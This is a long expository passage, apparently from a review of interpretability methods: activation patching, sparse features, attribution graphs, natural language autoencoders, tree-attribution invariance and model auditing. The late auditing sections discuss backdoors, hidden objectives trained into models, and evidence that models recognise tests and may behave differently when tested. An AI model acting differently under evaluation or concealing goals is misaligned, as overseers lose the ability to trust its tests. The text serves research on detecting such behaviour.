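1. Run the model on the same question about Oakland, and save the hidden state of "Oakland" at layer 15.
2. Run it on the question about Dallas, but replace the hidden state of "Dallas" at layer 15 with the saved one.
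3. Let the later layers continue as usual, and compare the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento".

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Run | Logit of "Austin" | Logit of "Sacramento" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Oakland | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Dallas, with Oakland's hidden state | 4.5 | 7.5 | −3 |

The patch moved the difference from 5 to −3, which is 80% of the way to the Oakland result. The later layers therefore use something in this hidden state that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. That may not be which U.S. state the city is in, because the patch replaced the entire hidden state, including the city's identity.

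A narrower change gives stronger evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced only the component for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". The Jacobian lens allows a similar edit, which measures how far a hidden state points along the vectors for two words, swaps the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

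The prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" has the answer "Paris", and the intermediate word "France" appears in neither. Swapping such intermediate words for others in the hidden states changed the model's answers. In the middle layers, swapping the country changed the answer much more often than swapping the capital did. The review takes this as evidence for a real intermediate step, rather than a general French direction shared by "France" and "Paris", which would mean that changing one also changes the other. In the review's own replication on Qwen, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

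Patching is slow because each hidden state or head needs its own forward pass. With 32 layers and 10 tokens, testing every hidden state takes 320 passes. Jantsch and colleagues describe a faster alternative, direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the answer's output vector. But this leaves out effects that pass through later layers. A head that only moves "Texas" to the end of the prompt, where a later MLP turns it into "Austin", could get a score near zero.

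The main weakness of patching is that it can create states that no text would produce. By layer 15, earlier attention heads may already have copied information about Dallas to other positions. After the patch, later layers receive Oakland from one position and Texas from others, and part of the measured effect may come from this contradiction. The validity condition for faithfulness also applies here, and for hidden states Madsen and colleagues interpret it as keeping edits within the range of values that occurred in training.

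### Removing heads, and the heads that take over

Researchers can also remove an attention head, for example by setting its output to zero (zero ablation), and measure how much worse the model does. Kadem and Zheng recount how Michel and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads of BERT this way and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest attention weights weren't always the most important. Voita and colleagues (2019) found that heads attending to neighbouring words had high weights but were among the least important, while heads attending to rare words had lower weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

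Zero can be an unnatural value for an attention head's output. If one entry of the output is always between 4 and 6, later layers may depend on it being about 5, in which case setting it to zero disrupts them regardless of what the head contributes on a particular text. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which removes only what varies from text to text. However, the average can still be a combination of values that the model never produces.

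Backup heads are a harder problem. When a head stops working, a head in a later layer may start attending to the same token and make up for the loss. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and head B adds 0.5, but B's contribution rises to 2.8 when A is missing. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by only 0.7, although A had contributed 3. Removing both lowers it by 3.5. Holding the other heads' attention weights at their original values while removing A prevents this kind of compensation, but makes the computation less like what the model normally does.

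### How an induction head continues a pattern

An induction head completes repeated patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". A head's calculation separates into two circuits:

attention score = (hidden state of the current token)ᵀ × W_QK × (hidden state of the earlier token)

what it copies = W_OV × (hidden state of the earlier token)

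W_QK combines the query and key matrices and determines where the head looks. W_OV combines the value and output matrices and determines what it copies from there. In the standard account, induction takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "Sally", a previous-token head looks one token back and copies the information that the preceding word was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches the key of any token that followed "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally".
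3. The induction head copies "Sally" into the hidden state of the second "Aunt", which raises the logit of "Sally" as the next word.

If the name were "Molly", the induction head would attend to the same position and copy a different word. This is why a model can continue a pattern it has never seen, even one made of random tokens. The attention weight shows only the result of the first circuit. To explain why the head attended to "Sally", we need to know what that token's hidden state contained.

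### Splitting hidden states into sparse features

Individual entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret because models represent more concepts than they have entries, so each entry takes part in many concepts. This is the superposition hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

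Each vector d is a feature and each a is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or size of the active features. This objective does not require the features to make sense to people. Researchers name a feature after training by looking at the texts where it is most active.

A transcoder is similar, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features stand in for the MLP's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

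| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

These errors build up over the layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

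### An attribution graph for an acronym

To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt by adding back whatever it missed. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed. The corrected model has exactly the same outputs as the original on this prompt, and the effect of one feature on another is now linear:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

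An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between tokens, features and possible outputs. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its input, which must pass a threshold for the feature to become active. The added corrections appear as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in.

In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position of the acronym. These activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which raise its logit. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at its start also support the answer. "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where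 the heads attend, which the method holds fixed.

A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. It calculates influence by adding up all paths to the output, weighting each path by the product of its arrows' weights, much as attention rollout does with attention weights. Two scores measure how much of the computation the features cover. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens instead of error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring what share of the inputs to each important node comes from tokens and features instead of errors. In the graph for one acronym, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while an ordinary transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Pruning the graph for another acronym from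 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Even a complete graph would describe the replacement model, and the original model could reach the same outputs differently. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the results pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so an attribution graph is better evidence for effects across a few layers than across many.

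On some prompts, the features miss the computation that researchers want to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues gave it a request for malware with scrambled spelling, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features can also be narrower than their names suggest. In a set of 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", no single feature was active on all 12, so the label "say 'during'" in a diagram refers to a group of more specific features that researchers put together by hand. Madsen and colleagues question whether features are the model's own units of computation at all. They cite a 2026 finding that sparse autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, so passing those tests isn't good evidence that the features are the model's own units.

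### Why a head attended where it did

Holding attention fixed makes an attribution graph nearly useless for the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The graph contains a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but nothing about why the head looked there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by writing the hidden states of both tokens as sums of features. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs:

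attention score = Σ over query features i and key features j of (feature i)ᵀ × W_QK × (feature j)

plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". The numbers in the next table are invented, but they follow the pattern that the researchers found.

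| Feature of the second "Mary" | With "token after 'Mary'" on "Sue" | With "name of aunt or uncle" on "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Nearly all of the score of 5.3 comes from two independent matches: the match in the standard account of induction and a match of meaning. A full explanation also has to identify which heads used their attention to carry the relevant information. For each arrow between tokens, the method therefore computes each head's contribution separately, multiplying its attention weight by the effect of what it copies.

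In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. When the researchers held the attention of the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that backup heads had been compensating.

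The method also helped with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the token "B". The new analysis found heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, which was active on "1945". Experiments that moved this feature to other options supported the explanation. The analysis did not show how the model computed the feature, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

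Kamath and colleagues studied how the model evaluates the statement that a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together, and other heads attended when the colour and the fruit didn't fit, as with "red". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the statement, but they found no clear evidence of this.

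These explanations cover the scores before softmax, so they don't fully explain the attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other tokens. Because the method uses sparse autoencoders on the hidden states instead of transcoders, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores differently, by finding small groups of directions in the queries and keys that represent a particular kind of information, such as the category of a word.

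### Describing a hidden state in words

Features have to be named, and graphs take hours to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to describe hidden states in English. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

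They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the hidden states)

Always guessing the average hidden state gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries of the preceding text, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The finished versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

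A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran several other checks:

- **Hidden codes.** Paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two copies were mostly not communicating through a private code.
- **Known facts.** The descriptions became more informative during training on five tests with known answers, but some gains were small. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.
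- **False claims.** The descriptions contained many false statements about the text, and training didn't reduce them. Statements about the general topic were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- **Edits.** At the end of a line of verse, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the hidden state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

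They also compared descriptions with attribution graphs. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active early and outweighed the tool's result.

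Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify a hidden state, and false statements can supply that information too. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention, but the name still pointed the reconstructor to the right topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results fit this objection. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false statements on a related topic harmed it more than deleting false statements on unrelated topics.

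The edits are better evidence, but Šekrst and Geld dispute how much they show. In another experiment, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may simply add the information "even numbers incur a penalty", much as a sentence in the prompt would. The experiment shows that the hidden state affects the choice, but not that the state contains a belief.

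Activation oracles answer questions about a hidden state instead of describing it freely, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains them for general use. Asking questions is convenient, but a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that one oracle invented a reason unrelated to the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that the confidence some oracles express in writing is also a poor guide to whether they are right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an oracle can fail to report a concept that the hidden state contains, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

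A verbaliser may also fill in likely details from its own general knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its verbaliser and the model it describes start from the same base model, and that its experiments don't separate this shared knowledge from what the verbaliser reads in the hidden state.

### Training a model to be readable

All these methods try to interpret models that were not trained to have readable internals. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (November 2025) are trained with most weights forced to exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and researchers can trace simple behaviours through small circuits. This sparsity makes the models less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge.

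Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B makes only the last step readable. Between the transformer and the output matrix, it has a module that divides the final hidden state into human-readable concepts and a remainder, so that

logit = (sum of the contributions of all concepts) + remainder

If a word's logit is 6, with 3 from "Mediterranean cuisine", 2 from "tourism" and 1 from the remainder, removing "tourism" lowers it to exactly 4, because the model calculates the logit from these concepts and the remainder. With a sparse autoencoder, the change may not be exact, because the autoencoder only approximates the hidden states of an already trained model.

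Training such a model requires labels for the concepts. Madsen and colleagues built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens. The concept module takes up 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size on benchmarks, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Some of the gap may therefore be due to less training rather than to the concept module. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the module made performance slightly worse, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. As computation increased, the models with the module predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

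The contributions are exact, but a concept's name may not describe everything the concept represents. A concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender, and the model would then use gender under a harmless name. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage. The module also doesn't explain how the transformer below it computed the concepts. If Steerling-8B answered "Austin" and the module showed a large contribution from a concept for Texas, a researcher would still need patching or a similar experiment to find out how the model got from "Dallas" to Texas.

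## When models with identical outputs get different explanations

Two language models could, in principle, give the same answer to every prompt even if one works out "Austin" by way of Texas and the other has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Activation patching could tell them apart, but leave-one-out could not, because it compares only outputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They argue that an attribution method should give such networks the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance.

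A method can use a model's internals and still give the same explanation for models with identical outputs. Background SHAP does this because it uses a tree's splits only to save time. Sufficient reasons and nearest counterfactuals do it too. So do gradients, because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the network's intermediate steps. MDI, path-dependent SHAP, attention weights and relevance propagation can all give different explanations for such models.

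### Two trees for one rule

The earlier rule with correlated features outputs 10 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Both features are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in another 40%, and each mixed combination makes up 10%. A tree for this rule can test A first or B first. The table compares the explanations of the two trees, with SHAP values for a case where A and B are both 1.

| Method | Tree that tests A first | Tree that tests B first |
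|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent SHAP | A 4.5, B 1.5 | A 1.5, B 4.5 |
| Background SHAP | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| MDI (Gini) | A 0.32, B 0.16 | A 0.16, B 0.32 |

Path-dependent SHAP and MDI both give more credit to whichever feature the tree tests first. Training could produce either tree, since splitting on A or B at the top reduces impurity by the same 0.32. In a forest where half the trees start with each feature, A and B would average 3 each, but a single tree doesn't average out the imbalance.

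*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two equivalent trees that training is almost equally likely to produce. For at least 27% of cases, path-dependent SHAP ranks a different feature as most important in each tree. The output for these cases is 1, compared with an average of 1.74. Calculated from the paper's numbers, the path-dependent scores are −0.49 for the first feature and −0.25 for the second in one tree, but −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. Background SHAP gives −0.395 and −0.345 in both trees. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and attribute the popularity of path-dependent SHAP to its speed.

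Equivalent trees are common in practice. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, listed all trees up to depth 3 that came close to the best possible training score. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants they found 12,785 trees on average, but only 2,135 different prediction rules. Some duplicates were trivial, with a last split that led to the same prediction on both sides. Without those, 3,913 trees remained. Their remedy is to rewrite each tree as a short logical formula, such as "A and B", that comes out the same for all equivalent trees. (They list SHAP among the measures that equivalence doesn't affect, which is right for background SHAP but not for the path-dependent version.)

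### One product, two orders of multiplication

Relevance propagation has the same problem. Sundararajan et al. showed it for early versions, using two small networks that differ in whether they subtract 1 before or after a ReLU. You et al. found it in AttnLRP, which gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. Their example is a model that multiplies its three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If the model computes 2 × 3 first, its final step is 6 × 4, so the 4 receives 12 and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each.

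| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's rule, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP's rule, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, with 0 for a missing input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row shows that scores can add up to the output without depending on the order of multiplication. But invariance doesn't determine the scores, since scores of 24 each and 8 each both satisfy it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that the invariance requirement compares two models under the same setup. Starting from a point other than 0 could therefore change the integrated gradients without violating it.

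You and colleagues also tested the problem on a trained model. Without softmax, attention is the product QKᵀV, which software can compute as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). They trained such a model on small images of handwritten digits and explained it in both forms, with the same weights. AttnLRP's scores for the two forms had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both forms, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. A method can therefore pass the invariance test and still poorly predict the effect of removing an input.

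An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. You et al. suspect that standard attention has similar problems, but they haven't shown it. They suggest treating a whole attention block as one step, much as researchers merge certain normalisation layers into the layer before them when explaining image networks. McTavish et al.'s formulas similarly remove differences in form between trees before the explanation starts.

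### A feature entered twice

Suppose a hospital's table contains two identical columns for maximum heart rate. In the earlier tree for heart disease, heart rate had an MDI of 0.22, of which 0.18 came from the top split and 0.04 from a later one. If both splits use the first column, that column scores 0.22 and its copy scores 0. If the later split uses the copy instead, the scores are 0.18 and 0.04, even though every patient's prediction stays the same.

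The copy can also change the scores of other features. If an outcome is "yes" exactly when two coin-flip features differ, each feature has an importance of ½ in trees that choose their splits at random. When the first feature is entered twice, the formula gives each copy ⅙ and the second feature ⅔. This is because the outcome becomes certain only once a tree has used both coin flips, and the second feature completes the pair two-thirds of the time, whenever at least one copy comes before it. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) derives the general result, in which the total stays fixed but features that have no copy can gain or lose importance. In forests that choose the best of a few randomly drawn features, a copied feature is also more likely to be drawn, which changes the trees themselves (Louppe, 2014, *Understanding Random Forests*).

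A tree that splits on the first column and a tree that splits on the copy agree on every real record, but they would disagree if the columns ever differed. They therefore aren't functionally equivalent, and implementation invariance doesn't require them to have the same explanation. Background SHAP credits only the column that the tree uses, while conditional averaging would credit the two columns equally in both trees. So people who want models with the same behaviour to get the same explanation have to decide whether behaviour on impossible inputs counts.

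### A forest rewritten as one tree

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) turns a forest into a single tree that predicts the same class for every possible input. The forest's thresholds divide the input space into cells, and the vote is constant within each cell. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for each block of cells by trying every way to cut the block in two and reusing the smallest trees for the two parts. The problem is NP-hard, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

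They tested this on six datasets with forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. On average, the forests had 51 leaves and the shallowest equivalent trees had 567. On pulsar data, the single tree was smaller than the forest, with 20 leaves to the forest's 43, but on breast cancer data it had 2,279 leaves to the forest's 61.

Any minimal sufficient reason for the forest's class is also one for the born-again tree. Checking such a reason is easy in the tree but can be very hard in the forest, so converting the forest moves the difficulty into building the tree. MDI, however, has to be recomputed because the tree has different splits. The tree reproduces only the class that wins the forest's vote, not the margin, so it can't be used to explain the forest's averaged probability.

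Many of the tree's leaves cover regions with no training cases, including impossible combinations such as pregnant men. When Vidal and colleagues removed splits that had training cases on only one side, the average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33. Accuracy on new cases fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest's predictions.

### Explaining a function or explaining a mechanism

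Sundararajan and colleagues argue for invariance because attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't mention how the model computes the output. They add that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training could end at either of two settings that give the same function. If the scores differ between those settings, they partly depend on the random starting values. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that such scores may encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure.

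Whether structure is unimportant depends on the question. Barez and colleagues describe research on circuits as aiming to explain how a model's components combine information to produce its behaviour. If one model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas and the other skips Texas, an explanation that is the same for both is either wrong about one of them or leaves out the difference. An explanation of mechanism therefore has to violate implementation invariance.

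I don't think this defends the methods that failed above.

Scores of 6, 6 and 12 depend on the order of multiplication, but nobody could recover the order from them without knowing the rule. A reader would naturally conclude that the third input mattered most. A useful explanation of mechanism states the order directly, just as a drawing of the tree shows which feature it tests first.

The harder problem for explanations of mechanism is that one network can have many valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. They checked every possible subnetwork and found 85 that did the task perfectly alone. Each of these could be read as a circuit of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. For each of two candidate algorithms,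 they also looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more such explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, which are far larger, but they argue that someone would have to show why. Anyone with internal access can read every weight, so the full computation is known, but it can be simplified in more than one way. One response they discuss is to require only that an explanation help people predict or control the model, not that it be unique.

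### Contesting a decision

Filom and colleagues, who work at a financial company, note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If the output in their example were a credit score, 27% of applicants could get a different main reason depending on which feature the tree tests first, even though both trees give them the same score and would accept them after the same changes. Explanations for applicants should depend only on the function the tree computes, because the difference between the reasons doesn't help applicants, and a lender could exploit it by choosing whichever equivalent tree gives less embarrassing ones.

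An applicant may also object that the lender's model used a forbidden feature, such as ethnicity, where another model would have used a near-perfect proxy. Settling this objection doesn't require explaining the mechanism either, because the two models respond differently when ethnicity changes and the proxy stays fixed. They are therefore different functions, even if they agree on every real applicant.

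### Repairing a model

Sundararajan and colleagues include debugging among the uses of attribution, and an invariant method can show that a model gives weight to the wrong input. That may be enough if the remedy is to correct the data and retrain, but editing the existing model requires knowing where the fault is. Replacing the component for Texas would correct a model that uses it as an intermediate step, but not one that has memorised the answer. Similarly, a developer can delete a faulty tree from a forest, but no single part of the born-again tree corresponds to it.

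Missing values give a simpler example. Suppose A is unknown and B is 0. The tree that tests A first can't get past its first split, while the tree that tests B first returns 0 immediately. McTavish and colleagues' formulas avoid this problem by using the rule instead of the path. They give a prediction whenever every possible value of the missing features would lead to the same one. On four datasets with half of all values missing, the formulas gave predictions for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did.

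### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If two models agree on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones, their mechanisms can't help anyone predict a difference. But people almost never know this about two large models. They know only that the models agreed on the inputs they tried. The mechanisms are then evidence about how the models will behave on other inputs. For example, a model that looks up a city's state and then that state's capital should cope with a newly founded town if the prompt names its state. There is no reason to expect that of a model that memorised a list of cities.

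This evidence is only as reliable as the account of the mechanism. The 85 subnetworks that Méloux and colleagues found all behave perfectly on the test data, but they may behave differently on other inputs, so a researcher who picked one could make the wrong prediction. Reading a tree's splits is less error-prone. If the hospital's two heart-rate columns come from separate sensors and one sensor fails, anyone who has read the splits knows which predictions will go wrong. Queries could reveal this too, but only if someone thought to enter two different heart rates for the same patient.

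## What internal access adds to queries alone

Internal access can do more than show that a forest uses two heart-rate columns. The table lists four possible gains over queries and a test for each.

| Possible gain | Test | Forests | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Could queries give the same answer with more computation? | Large for Shapley values | Large for some attributions |
| Exactness | Does the method prove its answer for every input? | Often, if the forest isn't too large | Only for facts about a single run |
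| Interventions | Does the answer require changing a part that no input changes alone? | Possible, but rarely needed | Yes, for explanations of mechanism |
| New findings | Do investigators find things that equally skilled questioners miss? | Yes, for rules about rare cases | Sometimes |

Internal access most clearly saves computation for trees, where TreeSHAP quickly computes values that would take days to estimate from queries. For a transformer that reads 1,000 tokens, one backward pass gives a gradient for every token, while leave-one-out takes 1,001 runs. But this saves computation only if the two methods give similar results, and they often don't.

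A solver can prove that a sufficient reason holds for every input to a forest, although some large forests are too hard for it. Methods for transformers give exact facts about one run, such as an attention weight, but these prove nothing about other inputs.

Interventions matter more for transformers than for random forests. Activation patching needs internal access because no rewording of a prompt replaces only the hidden state of "Dallas" at layer 15. Deleting a tree from a forest is also an intervention, but its effect can be calculated by averaging the remaining trees' predictions. If three trees predict 90%, 40% and 40%, the forest predicts 57%, and without the first tree it would predict 40%.

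Internal access could reveal rare behavior that queries would probably miss. Suppose a boosted ensemble has one leaf with a very large value, which a case reaches only if 20 yes-or-no features all have particular values. Random queries would find this combination about once in a million tries (2²⁰), but anyone who lists the largest leaves would see it immediately. A language model could similarly respond in an unusual way only to a secret phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible four-token phrases, and a transformer has no leaves to list. Experiments are needed to determine whether internal access reveals such behavior in practice.

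### Whether an audit needs more than queries

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss serious problems. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. Such tests have missed backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. If a separate filter blocks harmful outputs, auditors can't examine the model without the filter.

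With internal access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more formally that if a safe model and an unsafe one behave identically throughout a finite test, no analysis of their outputs can tell them apart. Examining their internal states can still distinguish them, provided that the states differ systematically on at least some of the same inputs. The paper doesn't claim that current tools can reliably detect such differences.

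*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for basing audits on queries. The same test works on any kind of model and still works after the developer retrains it. It costs less than an internal examination, so auditors can repeat it often, and it doesn't expose trade secrets. Most importantly, it directly measures the system's behaviour. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. If a tool recommends 40% of male applicants and 24% of equally qualified female ones, that is evidence of bias however the tool works. An auditor who found a representation of gender in the hidden states would still have to show that it affected the recommendations.

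The paper accepts that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that they may not provide enough evidence for a legal claim. It proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the tool doesn't discriminate, and decides how strong the evidence against it must be. The auditor then gets whatever further access is needed to gather that evidence.

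The two papers therefore agree that auditors need query access and that it is sometimes insufficient, but they disagree about how much more auditors should normally get. The case for relying on queries alone is strong for a hiring tool with a fixed list of features. It is weaker for a language model that may be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, because the model may then behave differently when tested.

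There is some evidence that models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026) used a verbaliser to describe Claude's hidden states in words. The descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned a suspicion in the destructive-actions test. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. The descriptions can be wrong, and nobody can check directly what the model suspected. But making the test inputs more realistic lowered the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions reflect something real.

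### Access between queries and weights

An auditor can have more access than a chat window provides without having a copy of the weights. The next table summarises the levels of access that Casper and colleagues describe. Each of the first four levels includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Queries | Test sets, hand-written attacks and automated searches that don't use gradients |
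| Limited internal information ("grey-box") | For example, searches guided by the probabilities of outputs |
| Indirect full access ("de facto white-box") | Gradients, hidden states and further training, all on the developer's computers |
| Full access ("white-box") | Copying the weights |
| Information about development ("outside-the-box") | Training data, source code, methods and internal test results |

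Indirect full access partly answers the trade-secret objection, because the auditor can run almost any experiment on the model but can't take a copy of it.

Query access also varies. In an ordinary chat, people write only their own messages. Someone who controls the model's entire input can also write the beginning of its reply, which is called prefilling, have it write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text with no chat format. None of this requires reading weights or hidden states, but many chat services don't offer it. These techniques worked best in several of the following experiments.

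### Looking for a hidden trait

To test whether internal access leads to new findings, researchers train a trait into a model and ask investigators to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three of the teams found it. Those three could question the model, analyze it with sparse autoencoders and read its training data. The fourth team could only question the model. It lacked both internal access and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered.

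Anthropic later ran a similar test with automated auditors. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. In earlier tests, internal tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the relevant training data, but this time the auditors had no access to that data. Auditors who could read descriptions of the hidden states found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools.

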